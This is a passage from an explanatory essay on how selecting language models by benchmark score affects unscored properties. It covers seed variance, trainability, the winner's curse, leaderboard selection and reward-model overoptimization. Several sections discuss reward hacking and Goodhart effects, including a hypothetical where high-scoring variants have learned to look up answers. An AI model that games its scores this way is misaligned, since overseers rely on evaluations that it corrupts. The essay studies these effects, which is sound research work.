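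The improvements can also be shallow. The researchers built a system that generates thousands of noisy copies of a model, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote on each answer. With a 3-billion-weight model, it reached 86.7% on GSM8K. About 19 points of the gain came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and about 12 from questions it had got wrong. A copy may therefore rank high because it puts its answers where the marking program checks for them, which may have little to do with its ability in chemistry.

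A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that broad pretraining may be what gives large language models so many different neighbours. They trained a simple network to continue curves. After training on many kinds of curve, its noisy copies continued the same line in many different ways. When the network was trained only on straight lines, nearly all the copies continued the line correctly, so selection had nothing to improve.

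### Does the variation shrink with scale?

BERT and ResNet-50 are tiny by current standards. A sceptic could argue that larger models trained on more data can differ less from one another, and that frontier developers, who compare candidates on dozens of tests, rarely find two with equal scores.

Some evidence supports the first argument. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of PolyPythia models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models became less alike even as they got better at prediction. Later, the larger ones became more alike again, but the smallest never did. However, the largest had only 410 million weights, and on rare words the models ended training further apart than they began.

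*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a preliminary stage of training on artificial data helps. For models with 3 billion weights, it reports benchmark averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 across three pretraining seeds. The score was stable, but BERT's score was stable too. The preliminary stage raised the benchmark average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but the model's ability to reproduce earlier text word for word improved with two seeds and got slightly worse with the third.

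More data also helped in the speech experiment. After Ginjala and colleagues doubled the training recordings and made them more varied, the seed mattered more than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. The table compares smaller and larger models in the same studies, including the assistant recipe Tulu 3. All figures are in percentage points.

| Study | Spread between seeds | Smaller model | Larger model |
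|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | Standard deviation, pixelated images | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Standard deviation, low-contrast images | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Standard deviation, objects in unusual settings | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Range, Common Voice errors | 8.57 (six seeds) | 2.66 (three seeds) |
| *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* | Standard deviation, paraphrase test | 0.80 | 2.24 |
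| Tulu 3 | Range, benchmark average | 0.3 (five seeds) | 2.6 (three seeds) |

There is no consistent decline. The range across three seeds is normally about two thirds of the range across six, so the fall on Common Voice is real but smaller than it looks. The increase on the paraphrase test probably reflects a known problem with the larger BERT, whose fine-tuning sometimes fails badly. The last two rows also show spread in the score itself, which makes ties less common. The image results are more relevant to unscored properties, and they changed in both directions even though the larger network had far more training data.

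Recent fine-tuning studies also find that seeds matter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, in language models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another, but on average they varied only slightly more than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The difference between the two was much larger in the BERT study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with new seeds and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest. Those error bars cover only the choice of test questions.

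The argument about ties is weaker. Exact ties are probably rare at the frontier, but two models can have different measured scores and almost the same real quality, as the paraphrase test showed. This view also doesn't require a tie, only a weak correlation between the score and the property. Scoring models on dozens of tests does more to limit the role of chance, because it leaves fewer properties unscored, and those may be related to a property that is scored.

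Direct evidence from very large models is scarce because repeating a pretraining run is expensive. *ReScraper* (2026) measured variation between seeds only for its smallest model, which has 400 million weights, and described this as common practice. Developers who already fine-tune several variants of a large model could learn more at little extra cost by testing the variants they reject before deleting them.

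## Do properties improve together among models of the same size and budget?

Two properties can be positively correlated across all published models but negatively correlated among the variants one team chooses between. Selection mostly happens among those variants, so its side effects depend on the correlation there.

This example uses invented scores for three small models and three large ones. Each model has one score from the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and another from after fine-tuning.

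| Model | Score after pretraining | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 40 | 54 |
| Small B | 42 | 52 |
| Small C | 44 | 50 |
| Large A | 60 | 74 |
| Large B | 62 | 72 |
| Large C | 64 | 70 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.95 across all six models, but −1 among the three small models and −1 among the three large ones. Someone who looked only at the correlation across all six would advise a team to keep the model with the best pretraining score. A team choosing among the three large models would then keep Large C, which ends up the worst of them.

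The covariance across the whole set is a sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{between group averages}} + \text{average }\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{within groups}}$$

In the example, this is 100 − 2.7 = 97.3. The difference in size contributes the 100, which is so large that we can learn almost nothing about the −2.7 from the total. When a team picks the best of several large models, only the part within groups matters.

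Later trainability is a good property for testing whether this happens in practice, because researchers have measured it directly. They fine-tune several versions of a model in the same way and compare the results. Most report the score after fine-tuning rather than the gain, and check whether the version with the best loss or benchmark score before fine-tuning also scores best afterward.

### Comparisons between different base models

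A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet learned to follow instructions. When base models differ greatly, their ranking often stays the same after fine-tuning. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples, and their ranking on a set of real software repairs did not change. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models identical fine-tuning, and they then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on the same kind of test. Three measurements taken before fine-tuning had ranked them in the same order.

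Four models would keep the same order by chance one time in 24, and three models one time in six. The best and worst models in *Before They Can Solve* were 33 points apart, whereas the five seeds of the smaller Tulu 3 model differed by a fraction of a point. A measurement that easily separates the three base models could therefore be useless for choosing among the five seeds.

Even between different models, the one that ranks higher on one test doesn't always rank higher on another. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on common knowledge tests and their later results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

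### Weight decay and trainability

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, the shrinking step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t$$

where θ′ is the weights after the gradient step, γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%. Developers usually set λ to 0.1.

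In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained groups of models. Within each group, the models had the same design, size and amount of training data, and differed only in λ. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety.

The clearest reversal came from OLMo-2 models with 1 billion weights, which trained on 140 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. Selecting on pretraining loss would have kept the model with a λ of 0.1, which had the lowest loss at 2.6088. The models with a λ of 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

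The gap in loss between the first two models is small. On average, the model with a λ of 0.3 gave the correct next token about 1.2% less probability than the first model did. The model with a λ of 1.0 gave it about 9% less.

The table gives the best value of λ among those that the team tried in each group.

| Model group | Tokens per weight | λ with the lowest loss | λ with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
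|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Lower loss often went with better results after fine-tuning. In the four groups with 20 tokens per weight, raising λ above the usual 0.1 improved both the loss and the fine-tuned model, and for the largest Llama-2 model the same λ was best for both. Every group contained pairs of models in which the one with the lower loss was also better after fine-tuning.

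These results are consistent if trainability is still rising with λ at the point where the loss is lowest. Raising λ slightly past that point then improves trainability somewhat and barely increases the loss. The correlation can therefore be positive across a wide range of settings, because bad settings harm both properties, but negative among the well-tuned variants that a developer would consider.

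Han and colleagues suggest why weight decay might help. With a higher λ, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal activity, so the model may have less to learn during fine-tuning. The models also overfitted their pretraining text less. The experiments don't establish that either effect causes the gain.

No group had more than ten models, and Han and colleagues call the correlations within groups suggestive. They also expect that lower loss may matter more than trainability for very large models or very long training runs, which would include most frontier models.

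### Learning rates and flat minima

Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the reduction makes the model less adaptable afterwards. It can also change which model looks best. When *ArchSpace* (2026) compared pretraining recipes with different learning rates and batch sizes, their order changed during this last phase. The order on benchmark tasks then differed from the order by final loss, so the team also considered the tasks when choosing a recipe.

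A possible explanation is flatness, or tolerance of small weight changes, which evolution strategies also favour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it should do less damage to what a flatter model has already learned. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of making pretraining produce flatter models, including larger learning rates and a shorter final reduction in the learning rate. In models with 20 to 150 million weights, all three improved results after further training on five datasets and reduced forgetting by up to 80%. A short extra phase of training for flatness cut forgetting by 31% in an existing model with 1 billion weights.

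Flatness also predicts some differences between fine-tuned models that loss does not. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of models with nearly equal loss and found that the flatter one did better on the task it had trained for in 57–77% of pairs. The paper also compared eight models on IFEval, a test of instruction following that was not part of the training. Their scores had a rank correlation of −0.71 with sharpness and −0.36 with loss, so flatness predicted the scores better than loss did. With eight models, though, −0.71 just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

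When the same paper varied the length of fine-tuning, sharper models tended to score higher on the training task (partial correlation 0.34) and lower on IFEval (−0.19), after adjustment for loss. This is the kind of trade-off the damage view predicts, but it is weak. Flatness added nothing to loss as a guide for choosing a learning rate and batch size by performance on the training task.

Comparing unlike models can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measured how much the weights of 72 language models could change before the loss rose by a fixed amount. Across all the models, this tolerance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a ratio calculated from each model's correct predictions. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.89 among the models trained with AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 among those trained with Muon, a newer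 algorithm.

### Checkpoints from a single run

A study of chemistry models comes closest to the invented example because it made the same comparison between model sizes and within one run. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters, then tested how well the models could learn to predict 36 chemical properties.

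Across seven model sizes, models with a lower pretraining loss mostly made better predictions. The researchers also compared 17 checkpoints of one model, from before training to the end of its fourth pass through the pretraining data. With a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple layer on its output, results for 26 of the 36 properties tended to get worse as the loss fell. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model instead, performance peaked before the model had completed its first pass.

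Of the 36 properties, 24 come from quantum chemistry, so they are not 36 independent tests. The model also had fewer than 5 million weights. Flatness was no better a guide than loss here, so the results for language models may not apply everywhere.

Overtraining, which means pretraining a model for much longer than is efficient for its size, can have a similar but milder effect on language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints had a lower loss on similar conversations, but their loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. Later checkpoints were also more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. As chat models, however, they were about as good as the final checkpoint, winning nearly half of their comparisons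 with it.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found a larger effect in the two checkpoints that differed by 6.5 points on GPQA after the same mathematics training. The better one was the earlier one, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. It also generalised better after further training than the final checkpoint did. The researchers chose these two because one did consistently well and the other consistently badly on a set of small tests, so most pairs of neighbouring checkpoints probably differ less.

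*No Second Run* reports an error in the other direction. It compared the scores of 23 pretraining checkpoints before and after a small amount of fine-tuning. The scores before fine-tuning could appear to level off while the fine-tuned models kept improving, so a team that stopped pretraining at that point would have stopped too soon. Some of the difference may come from the paper's use of different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

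Both problems have the same remedy, which *No Second Run* calls Tiny-SFT. The team gives every candidate checkpoint the same small amount of fine-tuning, then scores the result. The score then partly reflects trainability, but each candidate requires a short training run.

Choosing a checkpoint within a fine-tuning run is harder than the spread of scores suggests. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 75 runs and found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. But if the checkpoints are compared on limited data, the one that looks best may lead partly by luck. A selection method can also beat the common practice of choosing by loss but do no better than simply keeping the last checkpoint.

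### Models that score alike but learn differently

Sometimes sibling models get nearly the same score but differ a lot in trainability. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly pretrained model into six branches and gave each different data for the last 500 million tokens, an amount equal to between 0.1% and 1% of the earlier pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability.

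The next stage of training was also identical, but the branches differed widely after it. This happened with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A team that selected among the branches after fine-tuning would have been choosing almost at random with respect to how they responded to the next stage. The differences came from the last pretraining data, which a developer could record even if no benchmark detects its effect.

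Reinforcement learning provides a clearer mechanism. GRPO learns from the differences between a model's answers to the same question. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how large those differences are when every answer earns either 1 or 0. If the model has a probability p of answering a question correctly and writes g answers to it, the expected variance of the rewards is

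$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

This is zero when p is 0 or 1. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, while another has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Both score 50% on average. With eight answers per question, GRPO gives the first model no training signal, because all eight answers to a question earn the same reward. For the second model, about 99% of the groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers.

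Long fine-tuning pushes a model towards the first case, since it makes answers less varied. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a coding model with 3 billion weights for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and then applied GRPO. They measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts. As fine-tuning got longer, the highest share reached with GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481, averaged over three seeds. Versions that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it.

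*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* also gives many examples in which a high score after fine-tuning did not lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. It reports that high scores can be biased toward simpler or more uniform training data.

### Post-hoc reversal

A ranking can change without further training. Developers often finish a model by combining several versions of it. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights of several checkpoints from one run, and ensembling averages the predictions from several runs. Temperature scaling then corrects the model's confidence. After these steps, a checkpoint that is worse on its own can become the better choice, which Ranjan and colleagues call post-hoc reversal.

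The effect is strongest when many of the training labels are wrong. Ranjan and colleagues document this pattern more fully than they explain it, but they suggest that combining models may help more when the models vary more. A simple calculation shows how this could produce a reversal. If part of a model's squared error is common to all runs and the rest varies independently between runs, averaging the predictions of eight runs leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the rest to an eighth.

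| Invented example | Common error | Error that varies by run | One model | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10.25 |
| Late checkpoint | 8 | 6 | 14 | 8.75 |

The late checkpoint has learned more of the real pattern, but it has also memorised more of the wrong labels. If each run memorises them somewhat differently, averaging across runs removes much of this damage. Temperature scaling can reverse a ranking by loss more simply. A late checkpoint may predict more accurately but with too much confidence, which raises its loss until the developer corrects the overconfidence.

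The next table gives error rates from image classification, where the final model combined weight averaging, an ensemble of eight runs and temperature scaling. The team chose checkpoints either by their individual results, before combining them, or by the results of the combination.

| Dataset | One model | Choose, then combine | Choose by combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, original labels | 9.75% | 8.30% | 8.24% |
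| CIFAR-10 photographs, about 40% wrong labels | 46.84% | 44.30% | 42.88% |
| Satellite images | 43.20% | 37.95% | 34.93% |

With the original labels, the order of the steps made almost no difference. When 40% of the labels were wrong, error was lowest after about 5 passes through the data for single models and about 60 for the combined model. On the satellite images, a constant learning rate produced the worst single models and the best combined ones.

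Choosing a checkpoint before combining models can cancel the benefit of combining them. On the satellite images, a single model had a loss of 1.583. Weight averaging and temperature scaling raised the loss to 1.627 when the team had chosen the checkpoint by its individual loss, but lowered it to 1.554 when the team chose by the combined result.

Ranjan and colleagues expected something similar in language models, because many different words can reasonably follow the same text, which makes next-word prediction noisy even without errors in the data. They found reversals when they fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on conversations. Choosing by the combined result made the gain on MMLU more than 1.5 times as large.

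A team that plans to average or recalibrate its models should therefore do so before comparing them. Both steps usually take little compute, since weight averaging needs only a running average and temperature scaling adjusts a single number. Similarly, when a lineage merges several parents each round, the best pair of parents may not be the two models with the best individual scores.

### The measurement that would settle the question

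A table of correlations across many variants of a frontier model would answer the question much more directly than any of these studies. A developer could train several hundred variants from the same starting weights with the same budget, then measure each variant's score, other skills, calibration, refusals and the result of a small amount of further training. The table would show how strongly the score correlates with each of the other properties.

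The table should have a separate entry for each kind of difference between siblings (seed, learning rate, data and stopping point), since there is no reason to expect the same correlation for all of them. The developer should also test each variant more than once to correct for noise in the tests.

The number of siblings needed depends on the smallest correlation that matters. Around 120 would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.3. In the twenty-round illustration, selection made up for the loss in transmission at a correlation of 0.09, and distinguishing that from zero would take nearly 1,000 siblings. The 23 checkpoints in *No Second Run* are far too few for this. Checkpoints from one run also overlap, because each includes all the training of the earlier ones.

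Few teams would train 1,000 variants of a frontier model at once, but a team could combine the results of many smaller rounds. For each property, it would subtract each round's average from the values of that round's variants, which removes the differences between rounds, and then calculate one correlation across all the variants. A hundred rounds of ten variants would be about as informative as 900 variants from a single round, if the team also tested the variants it rejected.

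## Do shared gains survive strong and repeated selection?

A correlation measured among sibling models, even a thousand of them, describes only those models. A developer who relies on it usually picks from a larger pool or selects for many more rounds. The unscored properties may then not improve as expected, because the winner's lead was luck, the very highest scores came from rare errors, or the relation between the score and the other property changed.

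### The winner's curse

The largest of several noisy measurements is too high on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Ten variants that would each answer 60% of all possible questions correctly will still get different scores if each takes its own test of 400 questions. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the best of the ten will score about 63.8 on average, and the best of 1,000 such variants about 67.9. Both winners would fall back to 60 on new questions, and choosing them would not have improved anything else.

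*Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Suo, Wang and Li, 2026) measured how much of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead remains on fresh data. The networks infer a person's emotion from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, made while the person watches film clips. The team saved 80 checkpoints from each training run and used one pool of clips to pick the best of either five or all 80. They scored that checkpoint on a second pool, then swapped the pools and repeated the process.

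The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the team picked from 80 checkpoints instead of five. The network models the links between electrodes.

| Recordings | Pool used for picking | Other pool |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, same session as training | +6.24 | −1.24 |
| SEED, different session | +8.06 | +4.47 |
| SEED-IV, different session | +7.95 | +4.27 |
| SEED-V, different session | +9.08 | +2.75 |

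In the same session, none of the gain carried over, and the small fall could be due to chance (95% interval −2.67 to +0.26). When the network had trained on one session and the team picked and scored checkpoints on another, between 30% and 55% of the gain carried over. Results for a simpler network varied more, from nearly all of the gain on SEED to almost none on SEED-V.

The gains carried over between two pools from the same recording session. When Suo and colleagues instead used a separate session to select checkpoints, choosing among more of them brought no clear improvement in any of six comparisons. A checkpoint can therefore be a real improvement under one set of conditions without being better in general.

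### Reusing the same test

Repeated selection often reuses one test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. The weights stayed fixed. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version.

The final score was 13 to 20 points above the model's accuracy on 600 fresh questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the test had 256. On the task of sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the 16-question test rose 12.5 points, while accuracy on the fresh questions ended 0.6 points lower, which is no clear change. The larger test also led to better instructions for classifying questions, but not for school arithmetic.

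After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. Hu and Tang show that luck can then cause a steady decline. Suppose every variant is one point worse than its parent, and the error in each comparison has a standard deviation of one point. With four variants and independent errors, at least one will appear better than the parent in about half of the rounds. A team that keeps it will lose half a point per round on average, or ten points over twenty rounds, even though every change it accepted appeared to be an improvement.

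That calculation assumes that each round uses new questions. On a reused test, a version that won by luck keeps its inflated score, which later variants have to beat. This may slow the decline, but it may also block real improvements. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results. Testing the first and current versions on 64 questions not used in selection was a better check on progress because it removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. *PragReST* (2026) similarly chooses among GRPO checkpoints using a selection set that shares no items with its reported benchmarks.

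### Many private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users, who see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect its score. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average by luck alone.

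The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but the sizes it gives conflict. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for twenty. Gains that large would require real differences between the variants. Two different versions of a larger model did score 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them.

Even a real lead may mostly reflect these voters' preferences. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. These gains came from training, not selection, but selection could favor the same narrow gains if the variants differed in this way. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

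### Rare errors in the highest scores

Larger pools can create a different problem. We can write a model's score as V + X, where V is its real quality and X is an unrelated error. If both follow a bell curve, a very high score usually comes from a good model with some luck, because a huge V or a huge X alone is so unlikely. The average V among models with a given score therefore keeps rising with the score, however high the score gets.

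An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One enormous error is then the most likely cause of a very high score, and the model behind it may be ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the threshold for selection rises, the average V of the selected models grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed and V has no upper limit. They also prove that this average returns to the average of all models if the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with V.

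In a simplified example, one team uses a score with normally distributed errors and a reliability of one half. Another team's score is exact, except that one variant in a thousand triggers a fault in the marking program and gets full marks whatever its quality. If several variants get full marks, the team picks one of them at random. The table gives the winner's expected real quality, in standard deviations above the average variant.

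| Variants | Normal errors | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault has the same effect as a heavy-tailed error because the score can't distinguish quality among variants with full marks. It isn't strictly heavy-tailed, since a test score can't exceed 100%. With a hundred variants, the faulty score is the better one to select on. A team that studied a hundred siblings would have a 90% chance of never seeing the fault.

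An unscored property correlated with V would rise and then return to its average in the same way. It would fall below the average only if the fault were linked to worse behaviour, for example if the variants that got full marks had learned to look up the answers.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models. The models' ratings mostly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The largest sample had only 30,000 texts, so it could easily miss a fault that affects one text in a million. Their favourable result also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which they think is probably untrue in practice.

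### The best-of-n curve

The relation between a score and real quality can also change sign as selection gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this for answers from a language model. The model wrote n answers to a prompt, and a "proxy" reward model picked its favourite. A larger "gold" reward model, which took the place of human judges, then gave the answer its true score, R. The average gain followed the curve

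$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the chosen answers as a group differ from the model's usual answers. It is 0 for n = 1, 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The constant α is the initial rate of gain, and β is how quickly that rate declines.

The slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147, and is still 0.95 at n = 1,000. It reaches zero only at about 24 million answers. Going somewhat past the peak therefore loses little of the gain, and a team might not notice it.

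The researchers proposed the curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. They show that independent normal errors alone would make the true score rise steadily, so something else must cause the downturn. They attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

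The experiment selected among answers rather than models. It changed no weights and did not use any answer to generate another. The KL formula holds for the best of any n independent candidates without ties, so it also applies to selecting among models, but α and β would have to be measured again.

In a lineage, the KL from each round of selection can add up. Picking the best of ten variants in each of twenty rounds can reach a total KL of 28, about the same as picking the best of four trillion variants once. Repeated selection from small pools could therefore go past a peak that a single choice from a small pool would never reach.

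### Later work on the curve

The same researchers found a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The best-of-n curve, which is quadratic in d, fitted those results about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

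Stronger selection does not always lower the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so stronger selection does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under certain conditions, which best-of-n meets, the true score can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once as selection gets stronger.

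How strongly a team can select also depends on how much data its score is based on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the judge. The highest true gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but worse for the two larger ones.

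Under their theory, KL should grow like the logarithm of M. Since KL is close to ln n − 1 for large n, n can grow roughly in proportion to the data. A team that increases its pool a hundredfold without making its score more accurate is likely to go past the peak.

Collecting new judgements as selection proceeds may help more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that using k proxies in turn, replaced at regular intervals, raises the final true score from reinforcement learning by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same for each new proxy, which the paper did not test.

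### Two reversals in computer vision

Image recognition researchers selected network designs and training methods by ImageNet accuracy for years, so their field's history shows what can happen to unmeasured properties under prolonged selection.

One such property is similarity to the primate brain. Early work compared networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps monkeys and humans recognise objects. More accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, with an overall correlation of 0.92. The link was already weaker among the best networks.

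In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 135 networks and found that the relation had reversed. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%. The more accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and other features that the neurons did not respond to. The new recordings came from only two monkeys, each shown 14 images, but data from three other experiments showed the same trend.

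The reversal was avoidable. The team trained six networks with an extra term that rewarded them for using the parts of an image that people find informative. These networks predicted the neurons better than any of the others, without losing accuracy on ImageNet.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, place the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy and the amount of training data both predicted similarity to the brain below that level, but none of the design choices they examined explained the differences between networks above it. A superhuman network from 2023 was about as similar to the brain as a small one from 2019. The paper shares two of its three authors with the earlier one, so it is not an independent check.

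The trend in calibration also reversed. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. Temperature scaling corrected most of the overconfidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues then reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some of the newest and most accurate designs were also among the best calibrated.

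These reversals show that a correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next, and that a harmful trend can end when designers change their methods. They don't show what would happen among siblings, because these networks differ in design, size and training data.

### Selection limits in breeding

Long breeding experiments often reach a selection limit, where the selected trait stops changing even though the breeder keeps selecting. Sometimes the limit is physical. Maize bred for low oil content ended up with almost no oil, and mice bred to build small nests eventually used none of the cotton they received.

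A population can also run out of useful variation. Mice bred to build large nests stopped building larger ones, but when researchers crossed two such lines and continued selecting, the nests grew again. Each line had probably lost gene variants that the other had kept. Merging two model lineages that have stopped improving might help for the same reason.

Progress can stop even when plenty of variation remains. If the genes that make animals larger also make them less fertile, the largest animals leave few offspring. Some selected lines have died out. In a lineage of models, the ability to learn from further training could matter in the way fertility does in animals. If each winner learned less from further training than its parent did, the score could level off even though the variants still differed.

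Selection can change genetic correlations as well as traits. Suppose 80% of the variation in a score comes from differences that raise an unscored property as much as they raise the score, and 20% from differences that lower the property by as much as they raise the score. The correlation between the score and the property is then 0.6. If selection uses up nine tenths of the helpful variation and none of the harmful variation, the correlation becomes −0.43. If it uses up both kinds at the same rate, the correlation stays at 0.6.

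Helpful variation may run out sooner in models because some of it comes from a few large mistakes. A team can correct a badly chosen learning rate in one round. Every variant then benefits, so this mistake no longer contributes to the correlation. This fits the weight-decay experiments, in which bad settings harmed both pretraining loss and trainability, but the best settings for each were different. Unlike genes in a closed herd, though, new seeds supply fresh variation in every round.

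### Measuring the correlation in every round

A team could detect these changes by running ten lineages for twenty rounds, with ten variants per lineage in each round. It would measure the score and the unscored properties in all 2,000 variants, including those it rejected. It would also retest every winner on questions that were not used to select it.

The first five rounds and the last five would each give a correlation with a standard error of about 0.05, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.3 to 0.1 in most cases. A second set of lineages, in which the team chose each parent at random, would show how much the properties change from training alone.

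Each possible cause of failure would leave a different pattern in these data. If the problem is luck, winners will lose much of their lead on the retest, but the correlation between real quality and the unscored property will stay the same. If the relation itself changes, that correlation will fall from round to round. Rare errors are harder to find because they may not occur in pools of ten. The team could occasionally train a thousand variants and check whether the top few have the unscored properties expected from the rest of the pool.

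## Are losses a trade-off or an accumulation of unselected changes?

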